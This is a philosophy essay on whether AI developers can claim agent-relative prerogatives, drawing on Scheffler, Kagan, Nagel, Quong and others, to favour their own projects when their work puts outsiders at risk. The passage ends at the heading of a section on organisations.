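# Agent-relative prerogatives: whether AI developers may give their own projects extra weight when their work puts others at risk

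## What it means to give one's own projects extra weight

An organisation that builds advanced AI systems (a developer) sometimes has to choose between carrying on at its present pace and slowing down to make its work safer. Slowing down means giving up something, such as revenue, its position among rivals or perhaps the mission it was founded to pursue. Carrying on puts other people at risk of harm, and most of them have no share in the profits and no say in the decision. On a strictly impartial view, the developer should add up the expected gains and losses for everyone, counting its own no more heavily than anyone else's, and choose the option with the best total.

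Ordinary morality does not always require us, at least as individuals, to do what is impartially best. A doctor may take a two-week holiday even if her patients would gain more from her work than she gains from the holiday. Philosophers call this a prerogative, meaning a permission, but not a duty, to do less than the impartially best thing for the sake of one's own projects or interests. They have argued about its source and limits since the 1970s, nearly always as it applies to individual people. Whether an AI developer can also claim a prerogative, and how much of it remains once the developer's work endangers strangers, depends on what the permission consists of and what justifies it.

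Consequentialism leaves no room for prerogatives. As Samuel Scheffler describes it in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), the theory ranks all the outcomes an agent could bring about from best to worst, without favouring anybody. It then requires the agent to bring about the best one or, where results are uncertain, to choose the act with the highest expected value. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, ranks outcomes by the total satisfaction they contain.

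In his 1984 review essay *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, Shelly Kagan separates two complaints about consequentialism that people often confuse. The first is that it demands too much of the agent, who must keep making sacrifices as long as the good they do outweighs the agent's loss. The second is that it permits too much, since it lets the agent sacrifice one person for the benefit of others. A prerogative answers the first complaint. Answering the second requires a restriction, which is a rule against doing certain things to others, such as harming them, even when doing so would have the best result. A theory can have either without the other. Scheffler's hybrid theory, for example, has a prerogative but no restrictions, so people are always permitted to do what is impartially best but are not always required to.

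### The pianist and the headache

Thomas Nagel's *The Limits of Objectivity* (1980) argues that when someone has a bad headache, other people have a reason to want it to stop, just as she does. If she also badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, her reason to practise may be as strong as her reason to want the headache gone, but other people have little reason, if any, to care whether she practises.

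The headache gives rise to an agent-neutral reason, one that applies to everyone. An agent-relative reason applies to a particular agent because of that agent's own relation to something. Nagel's test is whether the general form of the reason has to mention the person who has it. "It would be in his interest" mentions that person and so states an agent-relative reason, while "It would reduce the amount of wretchedness in the world" states an agent-neutral one. If an event would benefit Jones and hurt Smith, then Jones has an agent-relative reason to want it and Smith has the same kind of reason to want it not to happen. Nagel insists that agent-relative reasons are objective, in that a bystander can see that the pianist has a reason to practise without having any such reason himself. Nagel took the two terms from Derek Parfit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons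 for Action*, he had called a version of the same distinction "subjective" and "objective" in an earlier book, which wrongly suggested that agent-relative reasons are not objective.

Nagel distinguishes the headache from the ambition, roughly, by whether the desire is involuntary or adopted. Nobody decides to want a pain to stop, but an ambition gets its value from the place a person has given it in her life, and an outsider can understand that value without coming to share it. He thinks one would have to be deranged to believe that it matters impersonally whether he can play all the Beethoven sonatas by heart. He concedes that a failed ambition produces some agent-neutral badness, because disappointment hurts, and that everyone has reason to care about people's general freedom and means to lead their own lives, much as they do about health. Christine Korsgaard, replying to Nagel, doubts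 that the distinction between involuntary and adopted desires best explains such examples, because she thinks values arise from relations between people.

The distinction helps clarify what is at stake in a developer's mission. Suppose a company wants to cure diseases with AI. Everybody has an agent-neutral reason to want the cures, because they would relieve suffering. But the company's wish to produce them itself, rather than have a rival do so two years later, is an adopted aim, and outsiders have about as much reason to care about it as about someone's ambition to play the sonatas. When such a developer says it would lose its mission by slowing down, the loss may include both a delay in the cures and the loss of its own chance to produce them.

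Nagel calls the reasons that come from a person's own projects and ties reasons of autonomy, and concludes that they allow her to pursue her aims "to some extent at the expense of" others. He adds that she must grant everyone else the same latitude towards her. Restrictions on how she may treat others are also agent-relative, but she cannot drop the reasons they give her as she could drop an ambition to play the piano, and with it the reason it gave her. In his example, a car has crashed on a lonely road, the passengers are badly hurt, and the only person who could lend another car is a frightened grandmother who has locked herself in the bathroom. The driver could get the keys by twisting her grandchild's arm. Most people see a serious reason not to do so, even though the passengers' injuries are much worse than the harm to the child.

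Nagel thinks that restrictions of this kind apply to what people intend, whether as an end or as a means, and not to harms they only foresee. AI developers do not intend the accidents their systems may cause, so on this account the restrictions do not cover most of the danger, though foreseen harm may still be objectionable on impartial grounds. Whether developers may impose these risks therefore depends largely on how much extra weight the prerogative lets them give their own projects.

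### The multiplier

Scheffler proposes that each agent may give her own interests "a certain proportionately greater weight" than other people's. The sentence in which he turns this into a test is hard to follow, and Kagan complains that, read literally, it compares a difference between two quantities with a proportion. Kagan's restatement is much clearer. Let O be the impartially best act and S the act that the agent prefers for her own sake. Then S is permissible as long as

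loss to others (from S rather than O) ≤ M × gain to the agent (from S rather than O).

A prerogative lets an agent count her own gains and losses up to M times as heavily as those of others, where M is the multiplier. If M is 1, the test is the same as the consequentialist's, and if M has no upper limit, it is egoism. The agent doesn't have to give her own interests any extra weight, so O always remains open to her.

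Suppose M = 5 and the pianist plans to spend Saturday practising, but a neighbour needs a lift to a hospital in the next town. She would lose 10 units of well-being by giving up the day, and the neighbour would lose 40 by missing the appointment. Impartially, she should drive, because 40 is more than 10. The prerogative lets her multiply her own loss by 5, which makes it 50, so she may stay and practise. If the neighbour stood to lose 60, she would have to drive.

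The number of people affected also matters, at least if losses simply add up. If three neighbours would each lose 20, the total is also 60. If a hundred thousand people would each lose a thousandth of a unit, the total is 100, twice the most that the pianist's prerogative allows. (Scheffler prefers a ranking of outcomes that is sensitive to how burdens fall on different people, so his total might differ.) An agent whose decisions affect a whole population can therefore be permitted very little, even with a generous multiplier.

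Scheffler's wording requires the agent to compare her choice with every better alternative, not only the best one, a detail that Kagan's two-option version leaves out. Suppose the pianist could also pay for a taxi, which would leave her 4 units worse off than staying at the piano and doing nothing. The neighbour, who hates travelling alone, would be 10 units worse off than with a lift. Doing nothing now fails the test, because compared with the taxi it saves her 4 units but leaves the neighbour 30 worse off, which is over the limit of 5 × 4 = 20. Paying for the taxi passes, because compared with driving it saves her 6 units and leaves the neighbour 10 worse off, well under the limit of 5 × 6 = 30. Similarly, a developer that compares only full speed and a complete halt may find that the formula permits full speed, but that may change once it also considers a precaution that requires little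 sacrifice.

Scheffler leaves open the value of M and whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never demand them, however much others stand to lose. He thought his prerogative would rule out certain projects altogether, such as a sadist's. Kagan replies that it would not, because the formula depends only on the sizes of the gains and losses. It also doesn't depend on who causes the loss, so on its face it covers harming people as well as failing to help them, a difficulty that needs separate discussion.

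Scheffler also considered and rejected a cruder proposal. It would let each person do as she pleases within a protected zone, say half of her time, and require her to do what is impartially best in the other half. She would alternate between being a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist. A company would be following the same plan if it spent half its budget on safety research and the other half with no regard for anyone, and the good done with the first half would not justify the risks created with the second.

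A prerogative is easy to confuse with an impartial argument for looking after oneself. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, observed that people know their own needs best and work hardest when they have something to gain, so the general happiness may be greater if each person attends mainly to his own. If Sidgwick is right, a consequentialist ought to favour himself and needs no prerogative to do so. This argument holds only as long as the facts support it. A developer that says it must stay at the frontier because more careless firms would otherwise take its place is making the same kind of argument. It claims a prerogative only if it says that it may stay even though the world would be somewhat better off if it left.

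A prerogative does not always protect its holder from interference. In Scheffler's hybrid theory, everyone may always do what is impartially best, which can include forcing someone else to give up a project he was free to pursue. A government might even have a duty to force him, though the serious harms of using force must be weighed too. So even if a developer does no wrong by carrying on, it does not follow that a regulator would do wrong by stopping it. Nagel hints at a similar division of labour when he suggests leaving much of the responsibility for impartial value to institutions such as the state, which can then shield private life from its demands.

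### Where the permission might come from

Nagel argues for reasons of autonomy by elimination. A utilitarian extremist might say that if the pianist's success would make the world no better, she has no reason to practise and had better get rid of the desire. Nagel finds this possible but not credible. The view comes from wanting to remove every personal perspective from the account of what has value, and he sees nothing to support that aim. If her ambition gives a reason, but not to everybody, the reason must be hers. When it is strong enough, it outweighs the claims that other people's interests make on her.

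Bernard Williams had come at the matter from the side of character, in a 1973 exchange with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. Utilitarianism holds people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. A person must therefore abandon the projects round which he has built his life whenever other people's projects have made that the best available option. His actions no longer flow from his own convictions, and Williams called this, in words that Scheffler quotes, "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". (Williams's example of a chemist who could take a job in a weapons laboratory bears more on a developer's staff than on the developer.)

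Taken at face value, the integrity objection is too broad, because nearly every moral theory except egoism tells people to drop their projects if things get bad enough. Scheffler therefore objects instead to a distinctive feature of consequentialism, which lets people attend to their projects only in strict proportion to the impartial value of doing so, while people in fact care about their projects out of all proportion to that value. A developer relying on this revised objection could claim some latitude to favor its own projects, but not a right to continue them whatever the emergency.

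Even the revised objection may have an answer. A consequentialist can say that the theory is for judging acts and does not require people to reason by the rule of strict proportion. If reasoning that way would damage them, they should reason differently. Scheffler does not try to settle whether this reply works, because he believes the objection has a firmer basis. From each person's own point of view, her projects matter out of proportion to their weight in an impartial sum. He calls this the independence of the personal point of view, and sees two sensible ways for a moral theory to account for it. The maximization strategy treats it as a fact about what makes a life go well. It counts the hardship of giving up a project as a real cost, then requires people to bring about the outcome in which as many people as possible succeed in their plans. The liberation strategy treats it as a fact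 about how human beings act, and frees them from the demand that their acts always be impartially best.

Scheffler concludes only that a prerogative is a rational response to the independence of the personal point of view, given one understanding of why that independence matters. Someone who understands it differently can remain a consequentialist without making a mistake. Scheffler also admits that the argument would not stop an egoist from asking for a prerogative with no upper limit. The argument therefore does not help in choosing M.

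In *Self-Ownership and Agent-Centered Options*, Seth Lazar (2020) argues that because people own their interests, they are entitled to a say in how those interests are used. On his view, whether a person's interest counts for or against an act is partly up to her. Like the older arguments, this one starts from something in a human life, and it leaves open whether an organisation has a point of view or a self to own.

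### Kagan's complaint

Kagan reviewed Nagel's lectures and Scheffler's book together and concluded that neither explains the permission. A good explanation has to show why the pianist may stay at home. It must not imply that she may stay even when a life is at stake and she would sacrifice nothing by going, or that she would do wrong to go.

Nagel's account struggles to explain why the pianist may drive to the hospital. If her reason to practise outweighs the neighbour's claim, then by going she disregards the weightier reason, and it is a mystery how that could be all right. David Heyd, whose book on supererogation (doing more good than duty requires) Kagan reviews in the same essay, has the opposite problem. Heyd says that reasons of autonomy and reasons to promote the general welfare cannot be compared in strength. The pianist is then free to do either, but she may practise even when the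 neighbour is dying, since no loss to the neighbour, however large, could outweigh her reason to practise. Kagan wonders whether any coherent account of reasons could avoid both problems.

He is also dissatisfied with Nagel's explanation of why adopted desires matter only to the people who have them, because he thinks it only restates that people who do not share a desire do not share it. He points out that Nagel did not need so strong a claim. Other people might well have some reason to want the pianist to succeed, but her having an extra reason of her own is enough for a prerogative.

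One objection to Scheffler is that the liberation strategy is an unjustified response to a fact about people. People do not in general act from an impartial standpoint, and the theory permits them not to. That fact alone cannot justify the permission, because treating whatever people are going to do anyway as permissible would lead to egoism. A limited prerogative also gives the personal point of view only part of the independence it seems to require, so its defenders must explain why it should get that much and no more. Scheffler himself saw that Williams's argument needs further justification too. Even if consequentialism damages integrity, one must still explain why that is a decisive fault in a moral theory.

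Kagan sketches two repairs. Perhaps a general requirement to promote the good could not motivate people as a genuine moral requirement must. Or perhaps commitments and close relationships are valuable and can exist only if morality leaves people some independence. He is not sure that either can be defended. On the second repair, if the prerogative exists to protect things like friendship and long commitment, it should allow the most extra weight where those are at stake, and a company's interest in market share would be a weak reason to invoke it.

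In the preface to his revised edition, Scheffler replies that the rationale for a prerogative seems to him "no less comprehensible or compelling than the rationale for consequentialism itself". That is a fair answer to anyone who treats consequentialism as the default view, but it shows only that the two views are equally well supported, and an agent who wants to leave other people with a loss needs a stronger justification. Lazar's proposal addresses the puzzle about Nagel more directly. If it is up to the pianist whether her interest in practising counts, then the opposing reason loses its force when she decides to set that interest aside, and she disregards nothing in driving to the hospital. This seems the neatest of the answers, provided one can accept the idea of owning one's interests. Kagan ended more bleakly, suggesting that if nobody can defend the belief that consequentialism demands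 too much, we may have to give up that belief.

### Value relative to the agent

Other philosophers have tried to derive ordinary morality from consequentialism by changing how outcomes are ranked. Portmore's *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions* traces the idea to the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1982), among others. It relies on agent-relative value, which is the value an outcome has relative to a particular agent, so two agents may correctly rank the same outcomes differently. Sen asked why Desdemona's death should have the same moral value from the position of Othello, her husband and killer, as from the position of someone who had no part in it.

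The main attraction of ranking outcomes separately for each agent was that it makes room for restrictions. Stephen Emet (2010) gives an example in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, in which John may not kill one person to stop George from killing two, and vice versa. To forbid both killings, a single ranking would have to place John's one killing as worse than George's two, and George's one as worse than John's two. No single ranking can do this, but a ranking for John and another for George can each deliver one of the two results.

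The method has difficulty accounting for prerogatives. Mark Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, states the theory as a rule that every agent ought always to do what will bring about the most of what is good relative to that agent. This rule gives an agent a choice only when her best options tie. Suppose the pianist's interests have five times their ordinary weight in her own ranking. If the neighbour stands to lose 40, practising scores 50 and driving scores 40, so she ought to practise, and taking the neighbour to hospital is wrong. If the neighbour stands to lose 60, she must drive. She has a choice only if the loss is exactly 50. Under Kagan's formula, the same multiplier leaves her free to do either whenever the loss is between 10 and 50. A company that used a single ranking and found that its own project came out highest would conclude that it had a duty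 to continue, and that anyone who urged it to pause was urging it to do wrong.

Douglas Portmore (2003) argues in *Position-relative consequentialism, agent-centered options, and supererogation* that an agent may choose whether to protect her own interests when the outcome that protects them is better from her position all things considered but morally worse. In *Précis*, a summary of his later book, he develops this into two rankings, one by the agent's moral reasons and one by all her reasons together. On this view, an act is permissible unless she has both more moral reason and more reason overall to perform some alternative.

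On this view, the pianist's own interests give her reasons, but not moral ones. When the neighbour's loss is 40, she has more moral reason to drive but more reason overall to practise. Neither option is better supported on both counts, so she may do either. At 60, she has more moral reason and more reason overall to drive, so she must. If she would otherwise spend the day half-watching television, which does little for her and nothing for the neighbour, driving is better supported on both counts even at 40. Portmore's view also permits a kind of generosity that the M formula does not cover. A woman may give her last painkiller to a stranger with a mild headache and put up with her own worse one, even though this is not impartially best. He also suggests that the test applies to whole courses of action, so that what matters is a reasonable balance over time between helping others and helping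 oneself.

The two rankings face an objection that looks much like the one Kagan raised against Nagel. Postow points out that on Portmore's view, a person who makes the sacrifice goes against the overall balance of her reasons. Morality allows the sacrifice, but she acts less rationally than she might have, which is a strange thing to say about everyone who does more than duty requires.

Schroeder's objection is more basic, since he doubts that "good relative to" an agent has a clear meaning at all. It cannot mean "good for", because promises and family ties sometimes require real sacrifice, and a theory that covers them must rank some outcomes as best relative to a mother even though they are worse for her. "Good from her point of view" also fails if it means only that the outcome looks good to her, because the theory would then explain people's duties by supposing that each of them is regularly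 mistaken about what is good. To illustrate the problem, he invents a rival theory, agent-relative "orangeology", which tells everyone to bring about the most of what is orange relative to them. Nobody knows what "orange relative to" someone means, and unless people already have some grasp of "good relative to" before they meet the original theory, that theory is no clearer than orangeology.

This matters because consequentialism owes much of its appeal to claims that anyone can assess independently, such as that pain is bad, and to the thought that it can never be wrong to bring about the best outcome. Schroeder (2006), in *Not So Promising After All*, had already argued against Portmore that relativising the good does not preserve the latter thought. "It is always permissible to do what is best relative to me" is a different claim, and much less obviously true.

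Portmore's later wording avoids the phrase. He ranks outcomes by how much reason the agent has to want them, and most people understand the claim that a father has more reason to want his own daughter saved than a stranger's slightly more gifted daughter. Emet is sceptical even of this when it comes to restrictions, because it seems self-centred to hold that a wrong deserves more of my disfavour when I commit it. But he accepts that a child's suffering deserves more disfavour from its parent than a distant child's does. The idea that an agent can have special reason to want an outcome seems sound enough when it rests on an attachment like a parent's, but it is much less clear that a wish to stay ahead of a rival firm is such an attachment.

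A developer that wants only permission to carry on does not need to settle this dispute. Under Scheffler's prerogative, outcomes still have a single impartial ranking, which is the same for the company, its competitors and the people its work puts at risk. The prerogative only permits an agent, within limits, to choose an outcome that is not the best. The company therefore has to admit that another outcome is better, and cannot claim that its own success is better relative to the company. It also has to show that others lose no more than M times what it would have to give up to bring about the better outcome.

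## Killing a rich uncle for his money: whether the extra weight covers harm to others

When the pianist stays at home and her neighbour misses his appointment, she fails to help him but does not hurt him. The formula does not distinguish between the two, and Kagan objected to this.

Most people believe that nobody has to give up $10,000 to save a stranger's life, and a prerogative that fits this belief needs a large M. Suppose that a woman would lose 1 unit of well-being by giving up $10,000, and that anyone who dies loses 1,000. She may then keep her money and let the stranger die only if M is at least 1,000. Now suppose that she would inherit $10,000 if her rich uncle died. If she kills him, she gains 1 unit and he loses 1,000, so any M that permits her to keep her savings also permits her to kill him, and any M low enough to forbid the killing requires her to pay to save the stranger.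 Assigning different numbers of units to the money and to death would move the threshold for both cases together.

The obvious remedy is a restriction against harming people. Common-sense morality seems to contain one, which is how it can let people keep their money for themselves yet forbid murder. Scheffler cannot use this remedy because he rejects restrictions. He finds them paradoxical, since they forbid harming one person even when that would prevent several harms just as bad, and he knows of no convincing rationale for them. Some of his critics took the uncle example to show why morality needs restrictions, while others thought it a reason not to depart from consequentialism in the first place.

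If the prerogative covers harming others, an AI developer may injure outsiders for the sake of its own projects whenever the value of those projects to the developer, once given extra weight, exceeds the harm.

### What the killer would gain

Scheffler replied in "Prerogatives Without Restrictions", an appendix to the 1994 edition of his book. He restates Kagan's point as a symmetry condition: if someone may allow a harm to avoid a certain sacrifice, then, other things equal, she may also inflict an equal harm to avoid the same sacrifice. But he points out that the sacrifices are seldom the same. Saving people from famine in distant countries takes money and rules out many things one would rather do, whereas not sending them poisoned food requires almost no sacrifice. The condition therefore permits much less harm than it first seems to.

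He thinks the uncle example hides a difference of the same kind. People generally mind losing what they have more than going without something they never had. More importantly, the inheritance comes with the other consequences of murdering a relative, such as horror, self-loathing, the loss of friends and perhaps prison, so a niece who forgoes it is probably better off. A large M magnifies her gain from the killing, but it has no effect if she gains nothing. Keeping her savings does spare her a loss, so with the same M, she may keep her savings but may not commit the murder.

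This makes the uncle's safety depend on his niece's character. If she were a psychopath who felt no remorse and expected to get away with it, she might gain overall from killing him, and the prerogative would permit her to do what it forbids to anyone with a conscience. Scheffler himself extends the objection by suggesting that ordinary people may recoil from killing only because they grew up with a morality that treats it as worse than letting die. His theory doesn't treat it as worse, so if everyone came to believe the theory, the recoil might fade, and the prerogative would then let ordinary people kill for money too.

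He answers that the recoil may come first, and that common-sense morality may appeal to people partly because it agrees with what they already feel. Besides, prison and ostracism do not depend on the killer's feelings, and having no qualms about a murder does not show that it is good for her. These are fair points, but I doubt that any of them answers the complaint. Murdering an uncle is wrong mainly because of what it does to the uncle, so an account that condemns the murder by appealing to the murderer's interests seems to give the wrong reason.

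The argument would also do little to restrain a company. A company doesn't feel guilt over what it has done, though its employees may. The contrast with the poisoned food disappears too, because refraining is often the more expensive option for a developer. Delaying a product by six months might cost it far more than a generous donation to the people the product would hurt.

### From single acts to general rules

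Scheffler also thinks that Kagan's example misrepresents the cost to everyone else by treating the two deaths as equally bad. If people routinely killed for private gain, the world would resemble Hobbes's war of all against all. Our present world, in which people seldom spend large sums on saving strangers, is miserable enough, he says, but few sane people would exchange it for that one.

But the formula assesses one act at a time, and a single murder does not set off general violence. If the niece keeps hers secret, other people behave as before. Scheffler therefore considers assessing rules instead of acts, as some consequentialists do, and asking which rule about harming is best given both the general good and people's interest in favouring themselves. He thinks it plausible that the best rule would forbid harming others except where the harm produces the best available outcome, because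 the public would gain more from the ban than agents would lose by obeying it. He calls this a "rule-hybrid" prohibition.

He does not work the argument out, and admits that someone would have to explain how to balance impartial and personal considerations at the level of rules. Others might draw a weaker conclusion from the same facts, either accepting only a rule of thumb, with exceptions for harms that do little damage, or holding that the original formula already forbids harms above a certain size. A familiar objection to arguments of this type is that the niece can agree that the ban is an excellent rule and still ask why she should keep it on the one occasion when breaking it would cause no wider damage.

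The appeal to general practice has more force against a company than against a secretive niece, because companies watch their competitors and soon copy what a rival gets away with. If a developer may endanger the public because it would lose too much by stopping, so may every rival in the same position, and the public faces all the dangers at once. A developer that asks for extra weight ought at least to consider what would happen if the whole industry took it.

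### A prerogative that stops at harm

Scheffler's remaining proposal is to rebuild the prerogative. The version in his book is a pure-cost prerogative, which looks only at the size of the losses on each side. He now considers a no-harm prerogative, which lets agents favour themselves only if they do not harm others in doing so. Under it the niece may keep her savings but may not kill her uncle. This still falls short of a restriction, because she may harm someone when that really is the impartially best thing she can do, for example when killing one person is the only way to save five. (A complete version, Scheffler adds, would also exclude lying and stealing for one's own ends.)

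An example in one of his footnotes shows that a no-harm prerogative is not just a more restrictive version of a pure-cost one. Edward has three options. The first is the one he likes best. It has the worst results overall, but it harms nobody and stays within the multiplier. The second would have better results but would require him to make some sacrifice and to harm someone. The third would have the best results but would require an extraordinary sacrifice from him. Under a no-harm prerogative, Edward may choose the first or the third but not the second, even though the second has better results than the first.

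Scheffler had started with a no-harm prerogative in his 1977 doctoral dissertation, but he gave it up because of an objection that he later decided was not conclusive. The objection is that the case for any prerogative rests on how much people's projects matter to them, and those projects matter just as much to people who pursue them by harming others as to people who pursue them by declining to help. Treating the two differently seems to require the view that harming is in general worse than allowing harm. But anyone who holds that view also has a reason to forbid harming even when it would have the best result, and a rule forbidding it is a restriction. On this argument, the no-harm prerogative relies on a view that also supports restrictions, which Scheffler set out to do without.

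To escape, he needs a reason to forbid harming people when it is not for the best, and that reason must not also rule out harming them when it is. The argument about rules would be one such reason, and he offers another that is more practical. Prohibitions on harming are easier to teach, absorb and obey than requirements to prevent harm, and they fit the way people naturally think about responsibility for what they cause. A theory with a prerogative has to permit some acts that are less than best and forbid others, and the distinction between harming and failing to prevent harm is a convenient place to draw the line. Neither consideration implies that harming is wrong when it is for the best.

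That is enough to show that the no-harm view is consistent, which is all that Scheffler claims, but it is only weak support for the view. If ease of teaching counts, it favors a restriction, because "do not harm people" is easier to teach than "do not harm people unless it would have the best results". Scheffler also refuses to say that the no-harm view must be right because it matches our intuitions, since restrictions match them too and he has declined to accept restrictions on that basis.

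If the no-harm version is correct, the prerogative gives a developer very little latitude. A company whose work would harm outsiders cannot justify continuing by giving its own gains extra weight. It has to show that continuing would be best overall, with its own gains counted the same as anyone else's.

### "It's mine"

All these repairs treat the prerogative and the restrictions as separate parts of morality. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, thought they were more separate than Scheffler had made them look. The permission to pursue what one wants and the prohibition on harming people both depart from consequentialism, but Bennett thought they had little else to do with each other, and that Scheffler wrongly suggested they were related by calling both "agent-centred". He thought it "crazy" to suppose that whoever accepts the prerogative must also accept the restrictions.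 Scheffler replied that he was delighted to hear this, because several of his critics had argued for something very close to the view Bennett rejected.

Daniel Muñoz has the opposite impression. His *From Rights to Prerogatives* begins with a runaway trolley heading for five trapped workers. A passer-by may not throw a man in front of it to save them, and the man does not have to throw himself. Muñoz thinks it would be bizarre if these two facts were unrelated. In both, the man gets to decide whether to sacrifice his body. The restriction on the passer-by comes from the man's right not to be harmed. Muñoz proposes that the man's prerogative not to sacrifice himself comes from the same right, which he holds against himself as well as others.

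More familiar rights, such as a right to non-interference, do not make an act permissible. A voter's right to vote freely does not justify a vote for a terrible candidate. An act can also be wrong even if it violates nobody's rights. For example, it would be wrong to dump sludge on the moon, even though nobody owns it.

A person can cite a right against herself to justify refusing a sacrifice, even though she waives that right as soon as she decides to do what it forbids. A woman who chooses to donate a kidney has consented to losing it, so Muñoz agrees that the right gives her no reason to refuse and cannot make donating wrong. But if she decides to keep the kidney, she has not waived the right. When other people demand that she justify herself, she can properly answer "It's mine," just as she could answer "It's theirs" if someone demanded that she steal a kidney. She does not have to claim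 that her interests count for more than the patient's.

This view rules out killing the uncle without relying on any choice of M. If someone wants the niece's savings for a stranger, she can answer that the savings are hers, but she can't say that about her uncle's life or his money. Her prerogative covers what belongs to her, and her uncle's rights restrict her just as hers restrict everyone else.

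Muñoz must explain why the kidney's owner isn't obliged to waive her right to it if donating it would do more good. He has to say that she has a further right not to lose that right, another not to lose the further one, and so on without end, which he admits sounds extravagant. He concludes that anyone who believes in both prerogatives and restrictions must either accept rights against oneself or give up the idea that the two have a common source. Someone who rejects the endless series of rights can still hold that having a say over my own things gives me no say over other people's. A developer that declines to give its profits to charity can reply that the money belongs to it, but it can't defend risking other people's safety that way. Even the appeal to ownership has limits, since Muñoz thinks that someone whose kidney could save a thousand lives would have to give it up.

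### The falling man

Some philosophers accept the symmetry between harming and not aiding and deny that it is an objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), several writers now hold that the extra weight people may give to their own lives, or those of people close to them, sometimes allows them to infringe someone else's right not to be killed. Jonathan Quong defends this view with a case from Robert Nozick. Someone has pushed a man down a well, and a woman is standing at the bottom. If he lands on her, he will live and she will die. She has a ray gun and can vaporise him before he lands.

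Many people think she may fire, but it is hard to explain why. A murderer forfeits his right to life by attacking, but the falling man has done nothing. In the Public Ethics Radio interview *Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (2012), Quong compares him to a falling boulder, which cannot violate anybody's rights. Killing him would not reduce the number of deaths either, since one person dies either way. Quong argues that morality lets people give their own life a weight "out of proportion to its objective or impersonal weight". This is very like Scheffler's prerogative, except that it openly covers killing an innocent man who still has his right to life. The same permission applies to the falling man, so he may shoot first if he can.

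Without limits, the permission would allow monstrous acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why it would not let someone eat a baby to avoid starving. Quong limits it to cases in which the defender faces death, or at least some serious harm, and he does not allow her to use other people. For this second limit he borrows Warren Quinn's distinction between eliminative harm, which removes someone who is a danger or an obstacle, and opportunistic harm, which takes advantage of someone's presence. The test is whether the defender would be fine if the other person were absent. The woman would be safe if the man were not in the well, so harming him is eliminative. But if she grabs a bystander as a shield against a bullet, the harm is opportunistic, because without him she would have no shield.

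The same test rules out killing the uncle. If neither he nor his money existed, his niece would have nothing to inherit, so she exploits him by killing him. A prerogative can therefore permit some harm to others without permitting murder for gain, provided that it depends on more than the size of the gains and losses. This seems to me a better answer to Kagan than any Scheffler gives, if the case of the falling man supports it.

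In *Justifying Defense against Non-Responsible Threats and Justified Aggressors* (2014), Uwe Steinhoff argues that the extra weight does not cover harm to others. He quotes Quong's admission that saving one life, even one's own, seems "not sufficiently important to justify infringing a person's right not to be killed". Quong had tried to overcome this doubt with another trolley case, in which a parent can save their child by turning the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Steinhoff agrees that the parent may do so, but points out that parents have a duty to protect their children, even if they secretly want the child dead for an inheritance, while people have no such duty to save themselves. The parent also diverts an existing danger, whereas the woman with the ray gun creates a new one.

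Steinhoff also offers counterexamples, including one in which a fan who values a rock star's life above his own shoots an innocent man so that the star can take the only place in a boat and escape a tiger. This shows that valuing a life highly is not enough to justify killing for it. But Quong can reply that his permission is for people defending themselves or those they have special ties to, and that admiring a singer on television is not such a tie.

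Another case is much harder to answer. Benita needs an oxygen tank to stay alive, and a thief has taken it. The tank is so heavy that he will have to leave it behind unless he can get into an approaching taxi. Benita cannot hit the thief from where she is, but she can shoot and kill the innocent taxi driver. Her life is at stake, and she would not be using the driver, since she would get her tank back if he and his taxi were not there. Quong's principle apparently permits her to kill him, but I cannot believe that she may.

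Steinhoff's own explanation of the well case is that the falling man loses his right not to be attacked, even though he is not at fault. People have a duty to one another not to pose unjust threats, and someone can fail in a duty without choosing to, just as a publisher that goes bankrupt may lose the exclusive right to an author's work. In support, Steinhoff notes that Western legal systems do not require people who kill an innocent aggressor in necessary self-defence to compensate the aggressor's family. If they had infringed a right, one would expect them to owe something, and Quong himself holds that infringements call for compensation.

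In *Quong on Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm*, Steinhoff (2016) makes a similar complaint about a later argument of Quong's. Quong's argument starts from Judith Jarvis Thomson's story of an unconscious violinist whose admirers have connected him to a stranger's circulation without asking. The violinist will die unless he stays connected for nine months, but nearly everyone agrees that the stranger may disconnect him. Steinhoff replies that this would illustrate a justified infringement only if the violinist had a right to stay connected, and Quong gives no argument for such a right.

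The intuition about the well is open to doubt. As McMahan (2018) explains, some people think the woman may not fire because the falling man has no more forfeited his rights than an innocent bystander has, and killing him is not the lesser evil. Steinhoff's account is awkward too, since it is strange that a man would lose his right to life because somebody else pushed him. I find that less strange than a principle that lets Benita shoot the driver. The case of the falling man seems to support at most a narrow permission to defend oneself against people who are themselves the danger.

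### A plea of commercial survival

If a company can hold a prerogative at all, and if we set aside for now that its work may only risk harming people, a developer might say that it is in the position of the woman in the well, because it will go out of business unless it does something that endangers innocent people.

The comparison fails first because the stakes differ. When a company goes bankrupt, its staff lose their jobs and its investors lose money. Those losses are real, but the people who suffer them survive. If Quong's permission covers only saving one's life or escaping a similarly grave harm, it does not cover keeping a company in business.

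A published version of his principle, which Steinhoff quotes, is wider. It allows people to infringe the rights of others in defence of anything that "belongs to you", provided that the harm is proportionate and that they would keep the thing if the others and all their property were absent. A company could try to rely on this, but only to protect assets it already has. Much of what a developer stands to lose by slowing down, such as next year's customers and a lead over its rivals, is something it only hopes to gain, like the niece's inheritance.

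Steinhoff doubts that the principle holds even when only property is at stake. In his example, a thief is about to load Beatrice's heavy statue into Christine's boat, which he is also stealing, and Beatrice blows up the boat to stop him. The boat is worth as much as the statue, and Christine has done nothing wrong. Steinhoff thinks, plausibly, that Beatrice had no right to blow it up. If she may not destroy a stranger's boat to save a statue of equal value, a company can hardly sacrifice strangers' lives for the sake of its finances.

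Quong's ban on using people, by contrast, would rarely stop a developer. Most of the harm its systems might do to outsiders would be a side effect, since the company would do just as well if the victims weren't there. (It would come closer to using them if it released an unfinished system to learn from the accidents.) So nearly all the protection Quong's limits give the public comes from the requirement that something as serious as a life be at stake.

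Outsiders are also more like Benita's taxi driver than like someone falling on the company. Their safety is an obstacle to the company keeping something it wants, but on Steinhoff's account they have lost no rights by being in the way. Even if Quong's permission did cover this case, the company would owe compensation to those it harmed. They would also have the same permission to defend themselves against the company, and would be using it to protect their lives rather than revenue.

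## The art gallery and the hired rescuer: whether an organisation can hold or borrow a prerogative

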